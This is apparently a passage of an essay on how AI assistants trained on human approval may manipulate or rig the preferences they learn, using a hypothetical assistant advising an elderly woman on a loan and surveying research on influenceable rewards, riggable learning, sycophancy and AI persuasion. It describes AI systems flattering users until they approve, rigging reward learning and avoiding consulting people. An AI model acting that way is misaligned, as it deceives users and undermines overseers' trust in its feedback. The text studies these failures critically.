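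Affection would explain a loan of a few hundred pounds, but lending most of her savings to a business with heavy debts needs more explanation, because she may not be able to replace the money at 68. Once she had shown that she relied on him, he would have to explain why she agreed. An old message in which she told her sister what she would sacrifice for him would help him considerably.

The nephew's pleading might not be undue influence. The House of Lords warned judges not to condemn a husband for behaving as a reasonable husband might, or for exaggerating somewhat about his hopes and fears for his business. A desperate nephew deserves similar allowance. That allowance does not cover hiding the debts, or demanding the money at midnight with two relatives backing him up and a warning that there is no time to call anyone.

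A large transfer to someone close to Ana should be enough for the assistant to take precautions, even if it can't prove any of this. It could talk to her while her nephew is out, explain what the business owes, and remind her that she can refuse. It should also mention that she could lend less, ask for security, or leave him money in her will. It should suggest that she speak to an independent adviser, partly because she may have come to defer to the assistant itself.

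If the assistant has to predict her answer instead, it should imagine her at her sister's house for the weekend, with the accounts and someone to talk to. In this hypothetical, she should still know that her nephew is frightened and still love him. If he has told the truth about Friday's deadline, the hypothetical should include the deadline too, which may leave her only one evening there.

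## Learners that change the preferences they measure

Ana's assistant may talk to her more often than her nephew does, so it could influence her too. Suppose its developers train it to maximize how much she approves of the loan decision a month after making it. It could show her the accounts and let her decide, or it could spend the month praising her generosity until she was delighted to have lent the money. Ana might sincerely approve either way, but the praise might work more reliably, because the accounts could leave her worried whatever she chose.

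Training reinforces whatever leads to high scores, and one way to raise the scores is to change the person who gives them. The assistant can therefore learn to change Ana's preferences without wanting power over her.

### Treating preferences as something the AI can change

Most reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model has five parts:

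- S is the set of possible states of the world, *s*, such as whether the money is still in Ana's account.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, θ. A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things.
- A is the set of actions, *a*, that the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′, starting from *s* and θ.
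- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

The AI's action affects θ′ as well as s′, so it helps to determine who will do the scoring later. Over *H* steps, the total score is

U = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

and someone has to decide which θ to put into it. It could be the person's initial state θ_0, their current state θ_t at each step, or their final state θ_H.

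Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if the AI does nothing, he returns to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. If we score doing nothing at 0, the totals for two steps, starting with ordinary Bob, are as follows.

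| Step 1, then step 2 | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, conspiracies | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| Conspiracies, nothing | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Conspiracies, conspiracies | −200 | 0 | +200 |

In the bottom row, ordinary Bob would score both steps at −100. If we use his current preferences at each step, he dislikes the first but likes the second, so the total is 0. If we use his final preferences, the converted Bob scores both steps at +100, including the one that converted him.

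An AI scored by initial preferences should leave Bob alone, and one scored by final preferences should convert him immediately. Over two steps, an AI scored by current preferences has no reason to favour either choice. If there were a third step, it should convert him, because converting him would then earn 100 and leaving him alone would still earn 0.

Carroll and colleagues think existing systems roughly match these choices, with some simplification. Recommender systems trained on clicks use current preferences. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closer to final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

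Relying on initial preferences preserves whatever the person happened to want when the developers measured them, even though it looks like the safest choice. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, then by that standard the AI should keep showing him conspiracy theories, and should persuade him again if he ever stopped believing them. Measuring his preferences again later might not help, since he would ask for more of the same.

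An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can also change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become a poet and come to hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would keep him writing anyway.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning length removes every incentive to influence people. Having the AI plan only a short way ahead works for current preferences in Bob's case, since converting him isn't worthwhile until the third step. But misleading headlines get clicks at once and lose readers' trust later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will choose them, while one that plans further may not.

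### Why the numbers can't settle which influence is acceptable

Bob's conversion seems plainly wrong, but the same numbers could apply to a harmless case. Suppose he hates the idea of running, and one miserable run would turn him into a keen runner. He might score the first run at −100 and later ones at +100, and many of us would be glad that somebody got him to go. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can change our view of the influence. Judges avoid this difficulty by examining how one person obtained another's agreement. This model represents that process only as a probability of moving from one θ to another.

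Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring the AI. One is to score everything by the preferences a person would have in a single privileged cognitive state, and they include coherent extrapolated volition in this category. Another such state would be Ana's when she is informed, rested and away from her nephew. This approach makes the choice of state explicit, but someone still has to defend that choice. The AI could also still push the actual Ana away from the privileged state, as Derek's assistant does.

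Their most cautious proposal allows the AI to act only if every cognitive state the person could reach would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved by one state's rating without getting worse by another's. Nobody could object that the AI had harmed one version of them to please another, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes. Ana's assistant could probably correct a mistyped account number, but it might have to stay silent about the debts if some reachable Ana would rather not have known.

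### Learning processes that the learner can rig

A learner can also influence what it learns about a person without changing the person's preferences. If Ana says no in the mornings and yes at midnight, an assistant that can act more easily on a yes could wait until midnight to ask.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that work out their goal while pursuing it. In the paper, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function *R* based on the whole history *h* of the learner's actions and observations. The paper defines two properties that a learning process can have.

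The process is *riggable* if the learner can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In symbols, let π be the learner's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *h*. The process is riggable if

Σ P(h | π) e(h), summed over all histories,

depends on π.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, so that everything the learner does merely gives it evidence about those facts:

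P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent recommends. The child can ask only one parent. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and being a doctor earns a reward of 1 if medicine is the goal.

Suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know which career they will name. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. The child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. The child will ask the mother even with a 1-point penalty, because that leaves 9 points, compared with the 1 available through the father. But apart from the penalty, each goal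 in this example earns the same whichever parent the child asks, so asking the mother is worse by both standards. The child scores 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, so the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask. The child can't rig the average, but the choice of parent still decides the career whenever the parents disagree.

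A learner that can change its own goal can make its task much easier, even if the change introduces no bias on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black on the toss of a coin and is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap its goals, so that its goal is for black to win when it plays white and for white to win when it plays black. Each goal still has a 50% chance, but the program now has to lose on purpose, which is easier than winning.

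Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple learners on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The money was worth 10 points to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step took away 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the learner avoided them. Until it asked, it could count banking as half of its goal, so it went straight for the money and earned 4.9 points by its own measure, but −0.1 by the parents' standard. Ana's assistant would behave the same way if it never asked her about the loan because it expected her to refuse.

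### Asking what the learner would have found out anyway

To introduce their remedy, Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an AI to maximize whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can then write the reward itself. If we instead tell it to maximize what someone *would have written* had we never switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own message about what would have been there otherwise.

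To apply this generally, developers fix a *default policy*, π_0, before the learner starts. The target is what the learning process would have concluded if the learner had followed that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π_0, μ) P(R | h), summed over all histories.

The learner only has to estimate what following π_0 would have revealed, without actually following it, and its actions can't change what that would have been. On the grid, the default policy π_0 was to ask the mother. When the learner knew she would say "doctor", it went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When it knew she would say "banker", it went directly to the money and earned 9.9, while the ordinary learner walked over to hear her answer first and earned 9.5. Similarly, Christiano's Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give in one unchanged state of mind.

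The remedy's first drawback is that someone must choose the default. In one version of the experiment, each parent was equally likely to give either answer. The ordinary learner asked the father, who was nearer, and scored 2.45 on average by the mother's standard, while the learner with the default scored 5.0. But the researchers had stipulated that the mother was right. If the father had been the better judge, the default would have made the learner rely on the worse adviser.

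If the assistant does nothing, which is the obvious default, Ana never sees the debts and her nephew has the kitchen to himself. A better default would be for the assistant to show her the accounts at her sister's house, in wording fixed beforehand, and ask her the next day. Whoever writes that default specifies the hypothetical conditions, so the remedy stops the assistant from tampering with Ana's answer but still lets the developers decide which answer they want.

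Developers also have to specify the learning process correctly in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify the process while it is running, it is almost certainly riggable, since the learner can influence those people. Fully preventing rigging therefore means giving up a chance to correct mistakes. They add that even "asking a parent" would need an exact definition.

Another drawback is that the target excludes anything good the person learns from the AI outside the default. If the assistant taught Ana to read a balance sheet and she came to care more about her independence, that change would not count. Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection to scoring an AI by the preferences people would have had without it.

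A fixed target also does not stop the AI from influencing the person to reach it. If the assistant is sure that Ana would have refused under the default, it gains nothing by changing the target, but it might still nag her until she refuses.

### When the system produced the final preferences

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will change what people want and tries to set limits on how. One of these limits, reflective endorsement, judges a whole course of events τ by the preferences the person has at the end. In the notation used for Bob, it is

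D(τ; θ_H) ≤ ε

where *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept. *D* is high if the person would now prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.

If the AI shows Bob conspiracies at both steps, the final Bob is pleased with both, so *D* is low and the AI passes. If it shows them only at the first step, Bob returns to his ordinary state and regrets what happened, and the AI may fail. The constraint therefore penalizes an unsuccessful conversion more than a successful one. The AI could also satisfy the constraint by leaving Bob alone, so the constraint itself gives it no incentive to convert him. But if the AI has another incentive to convert him, such as a reward for the time he spends watching, it can satisfy the constraint by converting him thoroughly.

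Any protection here has to come from the paper's other limits. One requires that the AI not increase people's factual errors. This would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from praising Ana's generosity for a month, because the praise need not contain any factual error.

Another limit restricts how far the AI may move people's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. This comes closest to what is needed, but one weakness is that it compares *expected* preferences, which are averages. If preferences are represented as numbers, an assistant that was equally likely to make Ana reckless or timid could leave the average unchanged, much as the chess program left its 50% chances unchanged.

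The limit also adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change is counted again at each step. A one-unit shift that lasts twelve months uses as much of the allowance as a six-unit shift that lasts two. If Ana learned something useful in January and remembered it, the lasting change in her preferences could use up the whole allowance.

Much also depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline for educational systems, and acknowledges that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. It leaves open the choice of thresholds, measure of dissatisfaction and baseline, which it treats as partly a matter of values.

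### Users who didn't regret it

Sharma and colleagues provide evidence about how often people endorse an influence that has misled them. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. They counted harm as *actualized* when the conversation showed signs of it, such as the person expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

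The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a validation set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers then grouped similar conversations and read automatic summaries, so nobody had to read users' messages.

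About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, usually because the assistant flattered users by confirming what they already thought, and rarely because it made things up. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

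In one group of about 50 instances, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other distortions, and appeared to act on them. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and the consequences included financial losses and isolation. Most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret, and some thanked the assistant.

In the separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of harm. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did somewhat better than expected from the raw ratings. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, the share of disempowering answers changed little.

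These results have limits. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. People who choose to give ratings may not be typical. The researchers saw only single conversations, so a user who regretted everything a month later would still appear in the data as a believer. They also warn that their automatic summaries weren't always faithful. But a developer who asked for approval at the end of the conversation would have had the same information as the researchers and recorded many of these users as satisfied.

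### Experiments on flattery and persuasion

Researchers can establish what caused people to believe something by randomly assigning them to different assistants. Conversation records aren't enough, since people who ask about a plot may already have suspected it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Half talked to a version that endorsed users' actions about as readily as commercial models did, and half to a version that did not. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

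Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four assistants: an ordinary model, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to flatter. How often people changed their opinions didn't differ significantly between the assistants. With only about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed a modest effect. An assistant that agrees with people also gives them little reason to change their minds.

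In a separate test where users challenged correct answers, the accurate assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet people found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate the flattering assistants significantly higher than the ordinary one.

Flattery from an assistant may also change how people feel about the alternatives to it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,400 American adults had either twelve sessions of flattering, neutral or challenging AI conversation over three weeks, or none. The effect named in its title matters for any test based on final preferences. If the assistant makes talking to her sister feel like hard work, Ana may prefer its advice partly for that reason.

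The largest experiments concern deliberate persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions and had prepared for about eight hours moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

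The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which cut the average number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims people heard barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. So if Ana says that a conversation taught her a lot, this is weak evidence that it did.

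A warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a general warning before an AI tried to change their views. In one study, another group also learned the AI's specific motives. A similar warning could be part of Ana's hypothetical conditions, since it gives her true information about who is advising her and why.

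### How much later approval is worth

A simple calculation shows why a learner can infer more from regret than from approval. Suppose half the changes in what users want come from good information and half from flattery, and that 95% of the well-informed users and 90% of the flattered ones approve of the change afterwards. These figures are invented, but we should expect high approval in both groups if flattery works.

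When a user approves, the chance that good information caused the change rises only from 50% to about 51%. When a user regrets the change, the chance that flattery caused it rises from 50% to about 67%. A learner should therefore treat regret as a warning, but it can't use approval to show that its influence was acceptable.

Approval is better evidence once the influence has worn off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The court in *Allcard* could rely on similar time away from the influence, since Miss Allcard stayed silent for years after leaving the sisterhood. If Ana had no contact with her assistant for several months and still approved of what it had persuaded her to do, her approval would be much better evidence than a thumbs-up given the same evening.

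But a system had persuaded those participants in a single conversation, usually under fifteen minutes long, and they had no reason to use it again. Ana talks to her assistant every day, so its influence may never wear off. She would also be giving her opinion after the money had gone, when it would be painful to admit that the loan was a mistake. It would be better to ask her before the transfer, using the fixed wording from the default policy, and to record that answer separately from anything she says after the assistant starts giving its own opinion.

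## When admissible conditions give different answers

Suppose Ana's assistant accurately predicts what she would decide if she were rested, her nephew were away, and she had a month to study the company's accounts and his honest plan for saving the business. She would lend him a tenth of her savings if she read the accounts first, but most of them if she read the plan first. Both hypotheticals seem admissible, since neither gives her a false belief, pressures her or alters her character beforehand. The assistant has two answers and no obvious reason to prefer either.

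### Why the order can matter

This may be path dependence, in which the same person ends with different values when given the same information in a different order. If Ana had only forgotten some of the figures, the assistant could remind her and her two answers might agree again. With path dependence, she remembers all the figures, but the order in which she saw them changes what she cares about.

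A perfect reasoner who learns two pieces of evidence in either order ends with the same beliefs about facts, by the laws of probability. But those laws don't determine how much Ana should care about her nephew, or how reading his plan should change that.

An invented model shows how the difference could last. Ana's position is a number from 0, where she cares only about her own security, to 100, where she cares only about her nephew. She starts at 50. The accounts pull her towards 0 and the plan towards 100. She gradually settles into a view, so the first document moves her half of the way to its end of the scale, the next a quarter of the way, the one after that an eighth, and so on. If she reads the accounts first, she drops to 25 and the plan then brings her up to about 44. If she reads the plan first, she rises to 75 and the accounts then bring her down to about 56.

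If both Anas then read the same further documents in the same order for the rest of their lives, the gap between them starts at 12.5 points and never falls below 9.6, because each document moves them less than the one before. If every document moved them by the same fraction, the gap would eventually shrink toward zero. So more information removes path dependence only if people keep responding strongly enough to it.

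Sometimes a person's choice determines their later values. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life they choose. In another case, someone deciding whether to marry will end up preferring the option they didn't choose.

Bykvist thinks that knowing how their preferences would change would lead people to a single verdict only when they want something on the condition that they will keep wanting it. Someone who wants to marry only if they would still be glad of it later can drop the wish on learning that they wouldn't be. But someone who thinks marriage is sacred doesn't think its value depends on whether they will be glad. Similarly, if Ana believes she owes her nephew help whether or not she later regrets it, a perfect forecast of her regret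 may not change her mind.

### How often people change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, including number of dependent children, time spent waiting and number of violent crimes committed. Each session had 60 comparisons, and participants could take part in five sessions over about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

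On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when some of the differences between the patients favored one and some favored the other. The researchers gave them no new facts between sessions, so this is evidence that people's moral choices are unstable, but not that the order of information changes their values.

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). This instability makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained an AI model on some of a person's answers and tested it on others, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2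 trained on many people's answers. The least stable people also became harder to predict as time passed after training, at least for models trained on three of the four sessions the researchers tried.

Many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI should follow the change, or they may have been tired, in which case the AI should probably ignore it. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

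### When people see that their choices conflict

Researchers can also show people that their choices conflict with a principle and see whether they give up the choices or the principle. The method is old, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people regard such conflicts as mistakes.

Many of these experiments use a problem from the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine drawing one of 100 tickets, with these prizes:

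| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A is certain, and then choose D over C. This violates the *sure-thing principle*, that we should ignore any outcomes that are the same whichever option we choose. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who follows the principle and prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

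In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of this problem, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. The most common pattern of choices still violated the principle. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet most of them obeyed the principle in Allais's problem. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call this result puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

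A later replication of the first experiment used 147 people and real payments. Each person read only the argument against their own choice. Afterwards, 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle switched to obeying it, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to violating it. The total number of violators therefore barely changed, from 60 to 61, even though 65 people had switched. If the researchers had given everyone the same argument, they could easily have concluded that reflection favours the side it supported.

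Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid arguments altogether. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices, and 237 of them repeated the task two to four weeks later. The researchers presented the same gamble in several ways, for example as two chance events in succession or as a single list of the overall chances of each outcome. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ.

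The returning students made conflicting answers consistent 46.0% of the time but changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't just revising whatever the researchers asked about. Between their first answers and the end of the second session, the inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the rate of circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. But students violated one principle, that what might have happened otherwise shouldn't affect a choice, about as often at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%), so some of them may reject it.

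But becoming consistent did little to make students' choices match across the two sessions. Before they reconsidered anything, 68.1% of their choices matched, and afterwards 72.2% did. Many students faced different sums of money the second time, which may explain some of the mismatch. Among those who faced the same sums, 77.7% of choices matched after reflection. A person can therefore remove most of their contradictions on two occasions and still end up with somewhat different preferences each time.

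When the students revised a conflicting answer, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think that students who gave the second reason had come to understand their preferences better. That may be right, but students might also give that reason if the questions had helped to create their preferences.

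Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people choose the principles too. They offered 110 people, mostly students, rules that would determine their choices between lotteries. One rule would select A over C for anyone who chose A over B and B over C. About 85% of people adopted each of the six standard rules, while about 10% adopted rules that prescribed the opposite.

People then made their own choices between lotteries, and in 468 cases these choices broke a standard rule they had adopted. When they saw these conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that people left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version where people faced more conflicts, they left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last ones.

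Changing a choice to fit a rule doesn't prove that the rule expresses what someone values. In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested a rule closely related to the sure-thing principle. When participants' lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether they had adopted the tested rule or its opposite. The researchers think online participants paid less attention, but the same is true of many people who rate answers for an AI company.

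### Counting only unanimous verdicts

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to rank options when people choose differently under different conditions. Option *x* ranks above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y*, under any admissible condition, when both are available. If C(X, d) is what the person chooses from a set of options X under condition *d*, the rule is

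x ranks above y ⇔ y ∉ C(X, d), for every admissible d and every X containing both x and y.

Suppose Ana can lend most of her savings, a tenth of them, or nothing, and her nephew's creditors have agreed to wait. In all four conditions below, she is rested and away from her nephew, and she reads both documents. She always chooses the highest-ranked option on offer.

| Condition | Ana's ranking, best first |
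|---|---|
| 1. Accounts first, a month to decide | A tenth, nothing, most |
| 2. Plan first, a day to decide | A tenth, most, nothing |
| 3. Accounts first, a day to decide | Nothing, a tenth, most |
| 4. Plan first, a month to decide | Most, a tenth, nothing |

If only condition 1 is admissible, the rule gives a complete ranking. As we admit the others, it settles less and less:

| Admissible conditions | Comparisons the rule settles |
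|---|---|
| 1 | A tenth above nothing, a tenth above most, nothing above most |
| 1 and 2 | A tenth above nothing, a tenth above most |
| 1, 2 and 3 | A tenth above most |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | None |

This would happen with any example. Each extra condition is another case in which Ana might choose the lower-ranked option, so adding one can unsettle a comparison but never settle a new one.

We can therefore get a more definite answer by excluding conditions, but the exclusions have to pass the blindness test. Ana's nephew can't admit only condition 4 just because it gives the verdict he wants. In Bernheim's later version of the theory, as Benjamin and colleagues explain, choices "merit deference" if made under conditions that help people process information. If Ana regularly misremembered the debts after reading the plan first, we would have a good reason to exclude conditions 2 and 4. That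 reason doesn't apply if she remembers them equally well in either order.

The rule also needs to handle noise. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. If we ask ten times, as Keswani and colleagues did with people who completed all five sessions, they have a 65% chance of departing from it at least once. Even one departure would make the rule leave the comparison unsettled. A learner should first estimate what the person usually chooses under each condition, although this means treating rare departures as mistakes.

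Even a unanimous verdict may not show what is better for someone. Bykvist describes a case in which positive numbers mean that a person likes a life, negative numbers that they dislike it, and zero that they are neutral. Applied to Ana, it looks like this:

| | Her view of the life in which she refuses | Her view of the life in which she lends |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she refuses | 0 | −2 |
| Ana, if she lends | 8 | 6 |

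Both Anas prefer the life in which Ana refuses. But the Ana who refuses is neutral about her own life, while the Ana who lends likes hers. Bykvist argues that how people feel about a life while leading it is what counts, so preferences between lives don't determine which is better. This is plausible, but a learner built on this view could succeed by making Ana easier to please. Unanimity at least requires that the Ana who is harder to please also approve.

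### Voting and averaging

If we count each of the four conditions as one vote, lending a tenth beats each of the other options by three to one. But the result depends on how finely we divide the conditions. We could split condition 4 into four cases, depending on whether Ana spends the month at home or at her sister's, and whether it is summer or winter. If she would lend most of her savings in all four cases, that option beats lending a tenth by four votes to three. Allocating seats in a parliament of simulated selves raises the same problem. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids it, because one contrary condition has the same effect as four.

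Voting can also produce a cycle. Suppose we kept conditions 1 and 4 and added only one in which Ana ranked lending nothing first, most second and a tenth last. A tenth would then beat nothing, nothing would beat most, and most would beat a tenth, each by two to one. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't produce such a cycle as long as Ana may have to choose from all three options at once, because it can't rank another available option above the one she would choose.

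We could instead average the amounts she would lend. If "most" means 80% of her savings, her four first choices average 25%. That might be too little to save the business and more than she can comfortably lose, so she might reject it under every condition.

Averaging Ana's verdicts makes the most sense on the evidential view, which treats them as imperfect measurements of the same thing, so their errors may partly cancel out. On the constitutive view, averaging would need another justification.

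### Small steps

Christiano suggests changing a person in small steps, with each version approving the next, which avoids choosing one distant set of conditions at the start. He considers this a useful way to find a better judge, especially while there are obvious problems to fix, but not a definition of what is good. He also accepts that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, because different ways of improving a person can favour different sides of their internal conflicts.

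Ratification would block some paths. The altruist, for example, can refuse to read the novel that turns its readers into egoists. But today's Ana would willingly read the accounts and the plan in either order. She would approve every step, yet the two orders would lead to different decisions. Whoever suggests the next step can therefore influence her decision, even if she is free to refuse.

Small mistakes can also accumulate. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that a hundred steps were all sound would be only about 37%. We could let today's Ana inspect the final result as well, but if she can veto anything that seems strange to her, she may reject what she would have learned most from.

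### Keeping options open

When the verdicts conflict, an assistant could favour actions that leave Ana free to choose later. Lending a tenth of her savings might keep the business going for a few months, and she could still lend more. It is also not her last choice in any of the four conditions. Lending most of her savings would be hard to reverse, and lending nothing might be too, if the business closes.

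Waiting helps most if something will settle the question in the meantime. For people whose moral preferences are still forming, Keswani and colleagues suggest presenting more cases and aligning the AI with the preferences they eventually form. But if the order of those cases affects which preferences form, the person may reach a stable answer that isn't the only one they could have reached.

Some choices can't be left open. Bykvist's philosopher can't spend a whole career in both Oxford and Sweden. They could try a year of fiddling first, but that year might start to turn them into the person who prefers that life.

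### Accepting that there is no answer

Perhaps neither lending nor refusing is what Ana would want on reflection, because reflection could lead her to either. Joe Carlsmith thinks we may be able to tolerate a lot of this indeterminacy. His possible idealized selves could disagree about many things, but hardly any would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would still be a mistake for him to do so.

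This response suits the constitutive view better. On the evidential view, one option may still in fact be better for Ana, and the assistant can look for other evidence of which one it is, such as records of similar loans.

The assistant may be able to answer narrower questions even without an overall answer. If her nephew suggests that she also mortgage her home, and she would refuse under all four conditions, the assistant can say that she would refuse, even though it can't say how much of her savings she would lend.

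## Whether a hypothetical endorsement binds the actual person

Suppose Ana's assistant has found conditions that give a single, stable answer, and under them a rested and fully informed Ana would lend most of her savings to her nephew's business. The loan might still be a bad idea for the actual Ana. The informed Ana understands the business well enough to check its accounts every week and demand her money back at the first sign of trouble, while the actual Ana would notice the trouble only when the repayments stopped.

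### Asking for advice

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy*. Philosophers often define a property that something has now by what would happen to it in other circumstances. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, gives the general form:

X is F if and only if, were X in circumstances C, X would be G.

The definition fails if putting X in C changes X in a way that affects the answer. Suikkanen repeats an example about a shy chameleon that is green when it sits alone on a leaf but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. If "red" means looking red to normal observers in good light, the chameleon counts as red even while it is alone and green. Shope, in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, rejects Rawls's and Brandt's definitions mainly because they contain conditionals of this kind.

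Southwood's *Contractualism for Us as We Are* discusses a squash player, Alma, who, after losing a match, can't shake her opponent's hand without punching them in the face. A fully rational Alma would keep her temper and so would want to shake hands, but the actual Alma should go and cool off.

Railton avoids this mistake by asking what the ideal advisor would want the actual person to want. The philosopher Michael Smith similarly distinguishes between treating the idealized person as an *example* to copy and as a source of *advice*. A rational Alma who knows about the actual Alma's temper would advise her to leave the court. An informed Ana who knows the actual Ana can't read a balance sheet might advise her to lend much less.

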